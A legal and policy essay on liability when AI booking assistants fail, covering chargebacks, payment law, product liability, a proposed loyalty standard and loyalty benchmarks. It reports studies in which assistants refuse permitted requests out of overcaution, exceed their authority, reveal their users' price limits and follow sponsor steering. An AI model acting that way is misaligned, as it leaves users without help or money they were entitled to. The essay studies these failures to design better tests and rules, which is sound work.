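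The European Law Institute's consumer rules protect the user more. Article 22 limits attribution of an assistant's actions to the user when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations, and the institute's summary doesn't mention any requirement that the seller knew of the departure. Making a $1,400 booking despite a clear $900 ceiling departs from those expectations, so the user would probably not be bound by it, even if the hotel did nothing wrong.

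At the institute's webinar in June 2025, Sophia Tang raised the traders' objection that this may be unfair to businesses when an assistant behaves unpredictably. The hotel has kept a room free, perhaps turned another guest away, and could not have known what limit the user had set. It didn't choose the assistant and can't fix it. Tang also thought some of the liability rules could burden suppliers enough to discourage innovation.

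The objection is strong where the hotel is concerned, but it doesn't follow that the user should pay. Of the three parties, only the assistant's supplier could have enforced the ceiling. The model rules include a chapter on suppliers' liability to third parties, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025), which could allow an innocent hotel to claim from the supplier. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, which leaves claims against the supplier untouched, the user would pay the hotel and then claim from the supplier. The liability cap would apply to that second claim, so the supplier could pay less than if the hotel had claimed from it directly.

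Businesses can settle the matter between themselves in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, working draft, 28 May 2026) offers four versions of a clause on unexpected outcomes. In the simplest, the outcome doesn't bind the party whose system produced it. Another lets that party object promptly, after which the two sides review what happened together. A third requires the party to give prompt notice that it rejects the outcome or accepts it after all. The last favours sellers most, because a party that fails to object promptly stays bound.

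Prompt notice is a sensible answer to much of the traders' objection, because a hotel that hears about a mistake within an hour can sell the room again. It would be fair to expect consumers to give prompt notice, provided the time is counted from when the assistant tells them about the booking, since they can't object to a booking they don't know about.

### Getting the $840 back from the card company

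In the main hotel example, nobody disputes that the user agreed to spend up to $900. The complaint is that the user got nothing for the money, and the most useful remedy may be a chargeback on the user's card.

A chargeback reverses a card payment. The cardholder's bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. If Example Bookings has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the $840 loss. A user who paid by card may therefore recover the money without proving that the assistant's provider did anything wrong, even when a lawsuit would be pointless.

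Under the US Fair Credit Billing Act, a credit card charge for services that the seller didn't deliver as agreed is a billing error, and the card company must investigate if the customer writes within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. Someone who books in January for a stay in August could easily miss that deadline. The card networks' rules generally allow more time, counting from the date when the customer expected the service, but they are contracts among banks, and a cardholder has no direct right to enforce them.

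Debit cards have weaker legal protection than credit cards. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, makes banks correct certain errors, such as a wrong amount or an unauthorised transfer. Paying for a hotel room that never existed isn't one of those errors, so a debit card user depends on the card network's rules. Someone whose assistant paid by bank transfer or in cryptocurrency may have no chargeback.

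Who bears the loss also depends on whose name is on the charge. If the provider collected the $840 itself and then paid Example Bookings, the card network treats the provider as the seller, and the provider bears the chargeback. No disclaimer in its consumer terms would prevent that, because its obligations to its own bank come from a different contract.

### Whether the assistant's payment was "unauthorised"

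The $1,400 booking is a different payment problem because the user never agreed to that amount. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days normally loses no more than $50.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this exception even when the person exceeds their authority, as when a relative with permission to buy groceries buys a television. The exception fits assistants badly because the user gets no protection from the bank under either reading of the assistant's role. If the provider counts as the person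 who received access, the $1,400 payment falls within the exception. If the assistant is only the consumer's tool, the consumer made the payment, so it isn't unauthorised either.

The case is harder to decide when a criminal tricks the assistant. The user never gave the criminal any access, and a transfer started by the criminal should count as unauthorised. But the bank could reply that the assistant started the transfer with valid credentials, and that the criminal merely persuaded it to. The rule was written with thieves and relatives in mind, and its wording doesn't settle whether a manipulated assistant is more like a thief or a relative.

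Under EU law, the test is instead whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. The second Payment Services Directive normally requires banks to authenticate the customer and, for an online payment, to link the approval to a specific amount and payee. A user who approves €840 to Example Bookings on their phone has authorised only that payment. If an assistant pays without the user's consent, the bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day. It can refuse if the user was grossly negligent with their security details, which might well include giving an assistant the bank password.

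The directive also has a rule that suits assistants better than anything in Regulation E. When a seller initiates a payment that the customer approved without an exact amount, the customer can reclaim the money within eight weeks if it was more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule could cover a hotel that charges €1,400 to a card on file when similar stays had cost €800, even though the customer authorised the payment.

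In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes that give an assistant a payment token and let the user control what it may buy. The schemes should prevent some overspending and produce better evidence of what the user approved, but they do less to decide who pays afterwards. ConductAtlas reviewed Visa, OpenAI, Stripe, PayPal and two other companies and found no clear division of liability for unwanted purchases among the AI provider, the card network and the card-issuing bank. Disputes fall under terms that the companies wrote for human shoppers.

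Better evidence can also hurt the user. A token limited to $900 would show that the $840 payment was properly authorised and defeat any claim that it wasn't. The user should therefore complain that the seller didn't deliver the service, because telling the bank "I didn't authorise this" may lose them a dispute they could have won.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even without proof of carelessness. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

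An assistant that reports a booking when there is no room could well be defective, but the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It leaves out purely financial loss, so neither the $840 nor the $310 qualifies. Breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves either, which excludes most of the oversharing that researchers have measured.

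If an assistant searching for a hotel confirmation wiped the user's private email archive, the user could claim the cost of recovering it under the directive, but could claim nothing if the assistant lost their holiday budget. The results can look odd, but product liability developed to deal with dangerous goods, and making manufacturers pay for every disappointed financial expectation would be a very different system. A purchase that goes wrong remains a matter for contract and national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

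### When the company's own software gives the wrong answer

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, is useful against a provider that blames its assistant. A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

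Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the company's website against another. The passenger received C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the fare they paid and the fare the chatbot had led them to expect.

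The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a seller's chatbot giving information, not a customer's assistant making a purchase. But its reasoning applies to one part of the hotel example. "Your room is booked" is a statement by the provider to its own customer, and the user relied on it by not looking for another room. On that reasoning, the provider is answerable for its own false statement, whether or not it is also responsible for Example Bookings. The user would still have to show that the provider was careless, which should be possible if nobody had checked with the hotel.

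The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) also tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's acts, just as they are for an employee's. This holds even if another company designed or supplied the system, so a start-up that builds its assistant on someone else's model can't blame the model's developer when the assistant misleads a customer. The guidance also expects businesses to monitor results, keep a human involved in checking decisions, and act quickly when something goes wrong.

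This covers the provider's own software better than it covers other companies. An employer is liable when an employee gives a customer false information, but an independent booking company isn't an employee. The regulator can fine a business and may be able to make it compensate consumers, but would be more likely to act on a pattern of false confirmations than on a single missing room.

### The remaining $310

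If the chargeback returns the $840, the user is still $310 out of pocket. An ordinary chargeback can't recover the $310, because the replacement hotel provided what it sold.

An American user under the terms now in use has probably lost most or all of that money. The user could claim it from Example Bookings, if the company is solvent and the claim is worth the trouble. The clauses on outside services may bar a claim against the assistant's provider. If they don't, and the court treats the $310 as a direct loss, a free ChatGPT user could recover $100 and the $20-a-month subscriber could recover $240. If the court treats it as a consequential loss, the user bears all of it under OpenAI's terms.

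A British user who paid by credit card may do better, because section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company liable alongside the seller for breach of contract on purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000. Unlike a chargeback, the claim isn't limited to the price, so it can include the extra cost of the replacement room. The user needs a contract with the company that took the payment, which is another reason to find out whether Example Bookings was selling rooms or only passing requests along. Elsewhere in Europe, the user's best option may be to have the cap struck out as unfair and then claim from the provider, if national law makes the provider responsible for the service or the provider was itself careless.

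The provider has the strongest case for leaving most of the $310 loss with the user if it reported the missing reservation promptly and the user ignored the similar room at $850. If the assistant instead kept reporting a confirmed booking until the night of arrival, the provider's false report caused nearly all of the loss, and its terms would protect it from the consequences of skipping a check it could have made for a few cents.

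## A standard of loyalty and diligence, and how to test it

Asking a hotel to confirm a booking costs a few cents and can save a user $1,150. A similar check on every weather lookup would be wasteful. A sensible standard would therefore require more of the provider when the user has more to lose.

The four-class standard in the table is a proposal. No legislature, court or certification body has adopted it, although most of its parts come from existing rules for human agents, trustees or brokers.

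| | Looking something up | Sharing personal data | Spending money | Acts that are hard to undo, or in health, finance or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission** | The request is enough | The user has agreed to share this kind of data for this kind of task | The user has set a price limit and approved the service, by name or from a list | The user agrees to this particular act after seeing its consequences |
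| **Vetting** | Screen out services with known security problems | Also identify the company and read its data terms | Also check its track record, refunds and finances | Also check any licence or insurance the work requires |
| **Checking** | Compare a second source if much depends on the answer | Software inspects every field before sending it | Release the money only after the hotel or other supplier confirms | Also have a qualified person review any professional judgement |
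| **Disclosure** | Keep the source in the record | Tell the user who will receive what | Also state any commission, who holds the money and who refunds it | Also show the best alternative and what the user can't reverse |
| **Loss** | The provider pays if it chose or used the service carelessly | The provider pays if it overshares, or if a service acting for the user misuses the data | The provider pays if a service acting for the user fails, unless the user knowingly chose one the provider wouldn't vouch for | The provider pays, holds insurance or reserves for this, and uses only services it will vouch for |

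Each handover has its own class, so one hotel booking can involve all four classes. Searching by city and date is a lookup, and sending the guest's name is sharing personal data. Paying for a room with free cancellation is spending money, while paying $840 for a room the user can't cancel belongs in the last column. A $12 cinema ticket is also non-refundable, so the last column needs a minimum amount, perhaps $50, that each user can change. Checking a pharmacy's opening hours is still a lookup, even though it concerns health.

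The class depends on what the outside service can do, regardless of what the assistant asked it to do. A search tool that can charge the user's card, for example, is a spending service. The class stays the same if a provider splits an $840 payment into 20 smaller ones, or if the booking service passes the work to a wholesaler.

For the loss row, any company that takes the user's money on its way to the hotel counts as acting for the user, even if it calls itself a reseller in its terms. Otherwise the user's protection would depend on wording they never saw.

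Only the required level of diligence varies by class. Loyalty requires the assistant in every class to ignore what services pay the provider when it chooses among them, even for a lookup.

### What other proposals leave out

Three American proposals for loyal assistants agree with much of this. The first, by Genasci Smith and colleagues, would oblige developers and deployers to disclose commercial ties that could influence the assistant, avoid steering users in ways that materially undermine their interests, get consent before certain high-stakes or sensitive actions, and use data from a task only to carry out the user's instructions unless the user gives informed consent to another use.

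They base their steering rule on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Their data rule is looser than the draft AI AGENT Act's rule, which users can't waive.

All four obligations concern loyalty or consent, and none requires the provider to investigate an outside service, check its work or compensate the user if the service fails. A provider could meet all four and still send $840 to a company with a long record of unpaid refunds.

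Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* defines loyalty by design as assurance that an assistant puts its user's interests above everyone else's. It proposes guarantees at five levels: the provider's governance, its handling of data, the instructions and tools that control the assistant, communication with other AI systems, and identity and payments. Communication with other AI systems is the level closest to delegation, and there the paper calls for secure protocols that make clear what each system intends and what the user has authorised.

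However, the scheme has only three positions: the consumer, the provider with its assistant, and the companies the consumer does business with. It has no separate position for a sub-agent. A booking service that works for the user would have to share the third position with the hotel, although the two owe the user very different duties.

The third proposal comes from the Loyal Agents Initiative, a Stanford research project. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) argues that providers should accept specific duties by contract without waiting for courts to decide whether they are agents. A sample contract covers loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and divides liability between provider and user. A separate file records the user's spending limits and approved sellers. The seller list addresses part of the permission problem, but leaves open who vets sellers before they are listed and who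 monitors them afterwards.

The three proposals are not fully independent. Two come from Stanford, and Greenwood also wrote Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, an account of an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School. Participants there argued that a promise of loyalty means little unless outsiders can observe whether the assistant keeps it. They suggested independent audits and simulated tasks, and Greenwood later built a test that uses simulated tasks.

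### The Loyal Agent Evals

Greenwood wrote or adapted 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. In each one, a model receives the contract's duties and the user's limits as standing instructions, then answers a single request in text. It might be asked to buy a television, but it doesn't use tools or spend money.

Seven small programs check the reply for specific behaviours, such as asking for confirmation or letting a seller's payment influence a recommendation. A language model then lists what the reply did, and a larger model compares that list with a written description of the right behaviour and gives a score from 0 to 1.

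In April 2026 Greenwood ran the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model passed the final judgement in 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios (82.5%) and in all seven business scenarios. It passed the confirmation check in all 47. Only three scenarios, two consumer and one business, tested a payment from a seller, and the model passed all three.

All seven failures were refusals of requests that the model had authority to carry out. When asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific sellers. It gave much the same reason for refusing to recommend a restaurant. The user's file limited what the model could buy, not what it could look up. Greenwood thinks the cautious language of the duties made the model refuse when in doubt, and recommends adding a clear duty to act, with examples.

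One of the seven is debatable. A user asked for a credit report on a man called John Doe to give to a bank, and the correct response in the answer key was to prepare it with care. Many careful human agents would also have refused, since nothing in the request indicated that Doe had agreed.

Some passes are generous too. The refusal to value the Honda passed the confirmation check because there was no purchase to confirm. In one of the two consumer scenarios about payments, the model recommended three televisions without the affiliate disclosure that the answer key called for. It still passed the payment check, and the final judge scored it 0.50, which was also a pass. Greenwood found and corrected a worse fault of this kind in an earlier version of the software, which gave passes for resisting commissions in scenarios that contained none.

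Greenwood acknowledges several limits. The scenarios aren't a sample of real requests, nobody has measured how much the judge's scores vary from run to run, and the judge, a language model, may share the blind spots of the model it evaluates. The test doesn't cover hidden instructions from outsiders or long tasks. Greenwood also states that it doesn't certify any product as loyal.

The small number of conflict scenarios is the most serious limit for anyone worried about commissions. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is

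(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that favoured the paying seller 78% of the time would still pass both of two tests about one time in 20. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 200 bookings, a tester would need 598 passes and no failures on cases that resemble real bookings. Software can easily generate that many cases, which would be laborious to write by hand.

### Tests of what assistants do

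In 2023 John Nay studied whether language models could recognise when a person in a written case had met a fiduciary obligation. More recent tests put the model in the position of the person who owes the obligation.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests models that act for one person while talking to another whose interests might differ. Its 75 test items include attempts to extract the first person's secrets. After studying more than 50 failures, Li and Shi wrote seven rules and added them to the model's instructions. With these rules, one Claude Sonnet model had a harm rate of 19.4%. That may be an improvement, but few people would keep a human agent who harmed them in almost one case in five.

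*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turns five duties from agency law into checks that a program can run on the record of a negotiation. The test's 1,764 scenarios cover matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. A model passes only if it reaches the right outcome without accepting terms worse than its user's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The program separately measures persistence and honesty towards the user.

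Across 17 models with publicly available weights, the pass rate ranged from 6% to 75%. Of all the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one duty. Models told the other side their user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. A simple rule-following program passed 92% of the scenarios, so the task was possible, although its author knew how the scenarios worked.

Liu also put a price on indiscretion. Applied to a buyer with a $900 limit who could get a room for $840 at best, Liu's measure of the benefit won by the assistant is

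benefit = (900 − price paid) / (900 − 840)

The score is 1 at $840 and 0 at $900. Liu's rule-following program averaged 0.70, equivalent to paying $858 for the hotel. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the average fell to 0.00, which would cost the hotel user another $42. Liu made the other side harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. The models also ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so the leading commercial assistants may do better.

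*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether an assistant stops to ask. It gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the user could undo the action. Three computer science students supplied the reference answers.

Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule, after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high agreement score can mean little. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so it hardly responded to the differences that should matter.

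The models also asked less often when doing the task themselves than when judging someone else's proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A certifier that only questions a model about what it would do could therefore approve an assistant that almost never stops to ask. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on the models' decisions, which is worrying for tasks that share personal data.

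When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they made the right decision at least 97% of the time. That is a good reason to write down which acts need approval, as the four classes do, rather than leave it to the model's judgment. But Liu found that neither better instructions nor a check in the software substantially raised the pass rate of the one model tested. Clear rules seem to help a model know when to ask more than they help it bargain well.

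*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether assistants stay within the authority a user gives them in ordinary language. It uses 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of AI systems exceeding their authority. According to Pochampally, assistants overstepped in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and more often under ordinary pressure than when an attacker planted instructions. Assistants that asked the user first overstepped less.

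Researchers can also measure steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats an experiment in which a sponsor's hint in the standing instructions led most models to recommend a flight costing about twice as much. Ten open models recommended the sponsored option 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. A provider could build that step into its assistant, but it has little reason to if it profits from the sponsored flight.

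In the same work, the researchers rebuilt the experiment from its published description and found three hidden software faults, each of which had moved a result by tens of percentage points. Because certification tests could have similar faults, certifiers should publish the code for their tests but hold back some scenarios so that providers can't train for them.

Providers already run large experiments, but *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for travel assistants, points out that these compare versions of a product by how many people book. By that measure, a message that steers someone to a worse hotel with a higher commission can score as well as one that finds a better hotel. In May 2026 no platform published a measure of whether its recommendations left travellers better off.

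None of these tests follows a whole delegation from the choice of a booking service to the hotel's confirmation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes this as a general gap, because tests tend to check whether the model picked a plausible action or whether the task ended correctly, and neglect the steps between. *DelegateEval* (2026) instead tests whether services run by AI deliver results that others can verify and keep their commitments over later tasks.

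A fuller test could combine methods that already exist. It could offer the assistant two similar booking services, one with a flattering description and one with a better record, and give it private facts the booking doesn't need. The chosen service could return a false confirmation. The tester would record which service the assistant chose, what it sent, whether it contacted the hotel and what it told the user.

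### Certification under the AI AGENT Act

Section 3(d)(4) of the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office would give such tests legal weight through certification bodies that the FTC could recognise. No provider or large platform could own or control such a body.

A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies with all the duties in section 3(g), including the limits on delegation. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same presumption in the bill as introduced. Certification, unlike registration, is optional, so a provider could rely on self-attestation instead.

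The presumption is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. An assistant might pass in March and behave differently in April because its provider has installed a new model or added 50 booking services. The certificate should be suspended after a major change until the body has repeated the relevant tests. It would also be safer to limit the presumption to what the body tested, since a test of whether an assistant protects personal data doesn't show whether it ignores commissions.

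Goodman objects that the auditing methods the Act needs don't yet exist. Investigators lack reliable records of an AI system's reasons and may be unable to tell which system was responsible for a bad outcome when several work together. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* programme lists verifying that AI systems comply with duties of loyalty and care as a current research topic, so its researchers don't regard the problem as solved.

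This is a strong objection to any rule that depends on a model's reasons, but much of the proposed standard doesn't depend on them. An auditor can ask the hotel whether a room exists and check the messages to see whether the assistant sent a passport number. To test for steering, the auditor can run the same 1,000 requests with the commission switched on and off and compare the prices. If users pay $12 more on average when the commission is on, the provider has a problem, regardless of the reasons the model gave.

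Goodman's objection still applies to one-off decisions that depend on taste or professional judgement, such as choosing a lawyer, because nobody can repeat them 1,000 times under the same conditions. For these decisions, the standard relies on the user's own choice and a qualified person's review, both of which can take a lot of time or money. Goodman doesn't think the lack of methods is fatal, provided public institutions can push the technology forward.

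### Cost, delay and small providers

For a large provider, the cost per booking is small. Spreading a $2,000 investigation over 10,000 bookings adds 20 cents to each. If the chosen service fails once in 1,000 bookings and each failure costs $1,150, paying for them adds another $1.15. The total of $1.35, plus a few cents for contacting the hotel, is about 0.16% of an $840 stay.

Delay is a more serious drawback. A sleeping user can't approve a non-refundable room, and someone else may book it overnight. The assistant can often avoid this by reserving a room with free cancellation, but sometimes the user will lose a good offer. The assistant can also be too cautious, as the Honda refusal showed. A certifier should count an unnecessary refusal as a failure, because otherwise an assistant that never did anything would pass every test.

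The standard is harder on small providers. A start-up with 100 bookings a year would pay $20 per booking for the same investigation, and the collapse of one booking service could bankrupt it. Lowering the standard for small companies would help them at the expense of their users, who lose the same $1,150. It would be better to let small providers buy insurance together and share the work of investigation, for example through a list of services that a certification body has vetted. A start-up could also limit its assistant to the first two classes and let the user pay the hotel directly.

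The draft Act counts people who run an assistant only for themselves as providers. They need an exemption, because they would otherwise owe the duties to themselves.

The American legal software industry suggests that companies can accept such duties. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the confidentiality of lawyer-client communications to an accountant who was helping the lawyer as an agent. Greenwood reports that companies selling software to law firms now commonly agree to act as the firm's agent, within limits, because lawyers need that protection. These companies accept strict confidentiality and limits on how they use the data. Greenwood hopes that providers of assistants will likewise sell loyalty as a feature.

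Law firms can read a contract and take their business elsewhere, but holidaymakers rarely do either. In Greenwood's April 2026 survey, none of the four leading AI companies accepted such duties in its consumer terms. Voluntary contracts are a good way to try out the standard, but protecting users who never read the terms will probably require legislation.

### Whether the rules are too rigid

At the European Law Institute's webinar, Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission welcomed the legal certainty the model rules would bring but warned that some were too rigid. A table with 20 boxes is open to the same criticism.

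The best protection is to specify results and leave the method open. The spending column, for example, requires the supplier's confirmation before payment, but the provider could get it through a protocol, a website or a telephone call. A future form of payment that automatically returns the money when no room exists should also satisfy the requirement. The boundaries between classes should also be easy to revise. Marie Jull Sørensen, who helped write the model rules, was open to using them as a basis for standard contract terms, which an industry can update faster than a parliament can amend a statute.

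Some rigidity is worth keeping, because a provider that could decide for itself whether a commission was harmless would have a financial interest in finding it harmless.

### Duties to users and duties to shareholders

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to Balkin and Zittrain's proposal to treat online platforms as information fiduciaries in their 2019 *Harvard Law Review* article, *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by collecting users' data and selling their attention to advertisers, loyalty to users would mean giving up much of that income, and the directors can't put both groups first. Khan and Pozen feared that courts would settle for a weak duty to users, which would leave the business model unchanged and distract from stronger remedies such as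 competition law.

Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance companies already manage duties to patients and clients alongside duties to shareholders, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. Company law also expects directors to seek profit within the law. A statute that forbids choosing a worse hotel to earn a commission makes that source of profit unlawful, so directors have no conflicting legal duty to pursue it.

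That resolves the legal conflict better than the financial one. A provider that earns its money from commissions would obey the statute but still look for the least loyal conduct it could get away with. Khan and Pozen are right that a duty works badly when a company's whole business depends on breaking it.

The problem is easier to solve for an assistant that books hotels than for a social network funded by advertising. A provider that charges users a subscription, or charges every booking service the same flat fee, earns the same whichever hotel the assistant picks. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by businesses. Sponsorship could bring back the conflict of interest if the sponsor owned hotels.

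Some companies may find that they can't make money without steering users. They could still run a website that advertises hotels, where visitors compare the offers and choose for themselves. But these companies shouldn't offer to choose for users.
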